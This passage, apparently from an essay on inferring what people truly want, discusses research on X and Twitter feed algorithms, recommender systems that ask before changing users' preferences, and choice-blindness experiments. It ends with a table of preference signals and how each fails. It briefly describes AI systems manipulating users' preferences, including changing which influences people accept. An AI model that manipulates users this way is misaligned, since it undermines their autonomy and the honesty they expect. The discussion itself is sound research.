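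Following an account on social media is a similar standing choice. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared following accounts with other behaviour on X. They asked 715 American users about their values and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. The table shows the average correlation between how users ranked the values and how strongly each kind of behaviour favoured those values. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal.

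| What the researchers compared with users' values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Posts they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People followed accounts that broadly matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that did not. Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are partly responsible, because people often reply to argue, and X can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. They have not tested this directly. The figures for replies are also uncertain, because replies were only 6.8% of the recorded reactions. If that share applies to the 961 reactions whose values the researchers could label, there were about 65 replies. Still, the results are a reason not to count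 every kind of engagement as approval.

### Asking people what they want

Surveys can cover things that no one has had a chance to choose. But respondents give up nothing by answering, so it matters a great deal who runs the survey. The shop gains from favourable answers when it surveys its members, and it can word the questions to get them. A consumer organisation with no stake in the result has less reason to do so. Some surveys are only partly independent. In the larger deactivation experiment, the research organisation NORC ran the surveys and Meta could not block the results, but several of the researchers worked for Meta.

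Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, used a survey to check whether Twitter was showing people what they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and had them install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

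Overall, people rated the tweets the algorithm picked only 0.06 standard deviations higher than recent ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement-based ranking made people spend more time on the platform. The political tweets the algorithm picked were also much angrier than the recent ones, by 0.75 standard deviations, and they made readers angrier.

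These ratings are better evidence of what people want from Twitter than the extra time they spend there, at least for political tweets. But the algorithm still influences the ratings. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds, so over time the ranking also affects which recent tweets they see. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and participants may have tired of answering questions about some 20 tweets.

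The researchers also simulated a feed that ranked each person's tweets by their survey answers. It contained less anger and less hostility between political groups than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Perhaps people want such a feed on reflection, in which case following their stated preferences will give them a one-sided view. But the simulation had only about 20 tweets to choose from, so it could not show whether people would welcome more civil tweets from their opponents.

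A consumer organisation could ask people like Elena whether they want the membership now, and whether they would have joined if both buttons had been equally easy to find. To answer the second question, Elena has to imagine a choice she didn't face, so her answer is less reliable than data from customers who saw the plain page. The organisation could use those data to check whether answers like hers are accurate on average, though not whether Elena herself would have joined.

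### Which influences do people accept?

A person may care how her preferences change, as well as which ones she ends up with. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues called this a "preference-change preference" in 2022. For example, Elena might welcome book recommendations that broaden her taste but object to pages that make it hard to say no.

Ashton and Franklin propose that recommender systems respect such preferences by asking first. If a system can predict how a recommendation would change a user, it could tell her and ask whether she is comfortable with the change. They compare this to film ratings, which warn people about a film's content before they watch it. A system could also tell a user what it thinks she likes, such as musicals from the 1970s, so that she can correct it. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, and a system that knew only about the dislike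 would never help him change it.

This would help decide which responses should count as evidence of what people value. If Elena comes to love history books after accepting recommendations, her later purchases reflect a taste that developed in a way she approved of. If obstruction led her to join and she rejects that kind of influence, the shop should not treat her joining as evidence of what she wants.

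Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could first change which influences a person accepts and then influence her with her permission. They argue that these higher-level preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, since a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they don't know how hard it would be for a system to change the higher-level preferences.

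The proposal also requires the system to predict its effects correctly and describe them honestly, which people can't easily check. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that users may be mistaken about how a system works, and that even its designers may not understand the strategies it has learned. Asking people whether a system changed them may also prompt them to say yes, because people tend to agree with what a question suggests.

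A researcher could test whether the service influences these answers by first asking people which of its methods they accept, then giving access to only some of those people, chosen at random. If those with access later accept more of the methods than the others do, the service has changed their answers. The earlier answers would then be the safer guide, though imperfect, since some people may have changed their minds because they learned that a method is harmless.

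### Reasons for choices nobody made

If the shop asks Elena why she joined, she may say that she listens to a lot of books and the membership saves her money. People can give such reasons even for choices they did not make, so her answer is weaker evidence than it seems.

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some cases the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had turned down, then asked why they had picked it. People noticed at most about a quarter of these switches. When they missed the switch, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the face in their hand had. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

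People can fail to notice changes to their stated moral views, as they can with their choices between faces. In a 2012 experiment, Hall, Johansson and a colleague secretly reversed some of people's answers to a survey about moral questions. Of the 160 participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued for it. In later work, people who had accepted a face they had not chosen as their own choice also became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again.

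These experiments show that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of why someone chose, or even that she chose at all. They don't show that people have no preferences, since many of the choices were between similar options, and a lifelong vegetarian would presumably notice if told she had ordered a steak. The shop would learn more by checking whether Elena's later behaviour fits the reason she gave. If she joined to save money on books, she should be listening to at least one a month.

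### Combining the evidence

Suppose Elena restarts her membership after the pause, turns off automatic renewal, and tells a consumer organisation that she would have bought only the book if the page had been clearer. These responses are compatible because they concern different choices. She wants the membership now, does not want to commit to it indefinitely, and probably did not want it when she joined. The shop should not use her decision to restart as evidence that the original page gave her what she wanted.

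| Signal | What it supports | How it fails | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice against the push | The person preferred the option they held out for | They may be rejecting the persuader | Direction and strength of the push, number of requests, people who left without answering |
| Same choice under opposing persuaders | The person's preference does not depend on which side is pushing | People repeat their first answer, or the persuaders differ in skill or share an interest | Order of the pushes, what each side said, who paid them |
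| Cancellation, refund or regret | The person does not want to continue, or is unhappy with the result | Obstruction and inattention hide it, refunds reward it, and deceived people may never regret | Steps needed to leave, whether the person noticed the charge, their circumstances, offers to stay |
| Rating given later | The person approves after experience | People come to like what they chose, and those who left may not be asked | A date fixed in advance, earlier ratings, answers from people who left |
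| Payment to receive or avoid an influence | How much the person wants the influence itself | Answers depend on income, wording and what others do | The exact choices, the chance that each one counts, who asked, the person's income |
| Choice after a period away | The preference lasts without constant exposure | Habit, social ties, locked content and forgetting affect the choice | Length of the break, what people did instead, choices of a comparison group |
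| Setting chosen by the person | A standing preference about future options | Many people keep the default or can't find the setting | The default, steps needed to change it, when the person changed it |
| Survey by a party with no stake | What people say they want, including things they can't yet choose | Answers cost nothing and depend on wording | Who paid for the survey, exact wording, order of questions, who did not answer |
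| Preference about influence | Which ways of changing their wants the person accepts | The persuader may change this preference too | What the person knew, and whether they answered before or after exposure |
| Stated reason | What the person considers a good reason | People explain choices they did not make | Whether later choices fit the reason |
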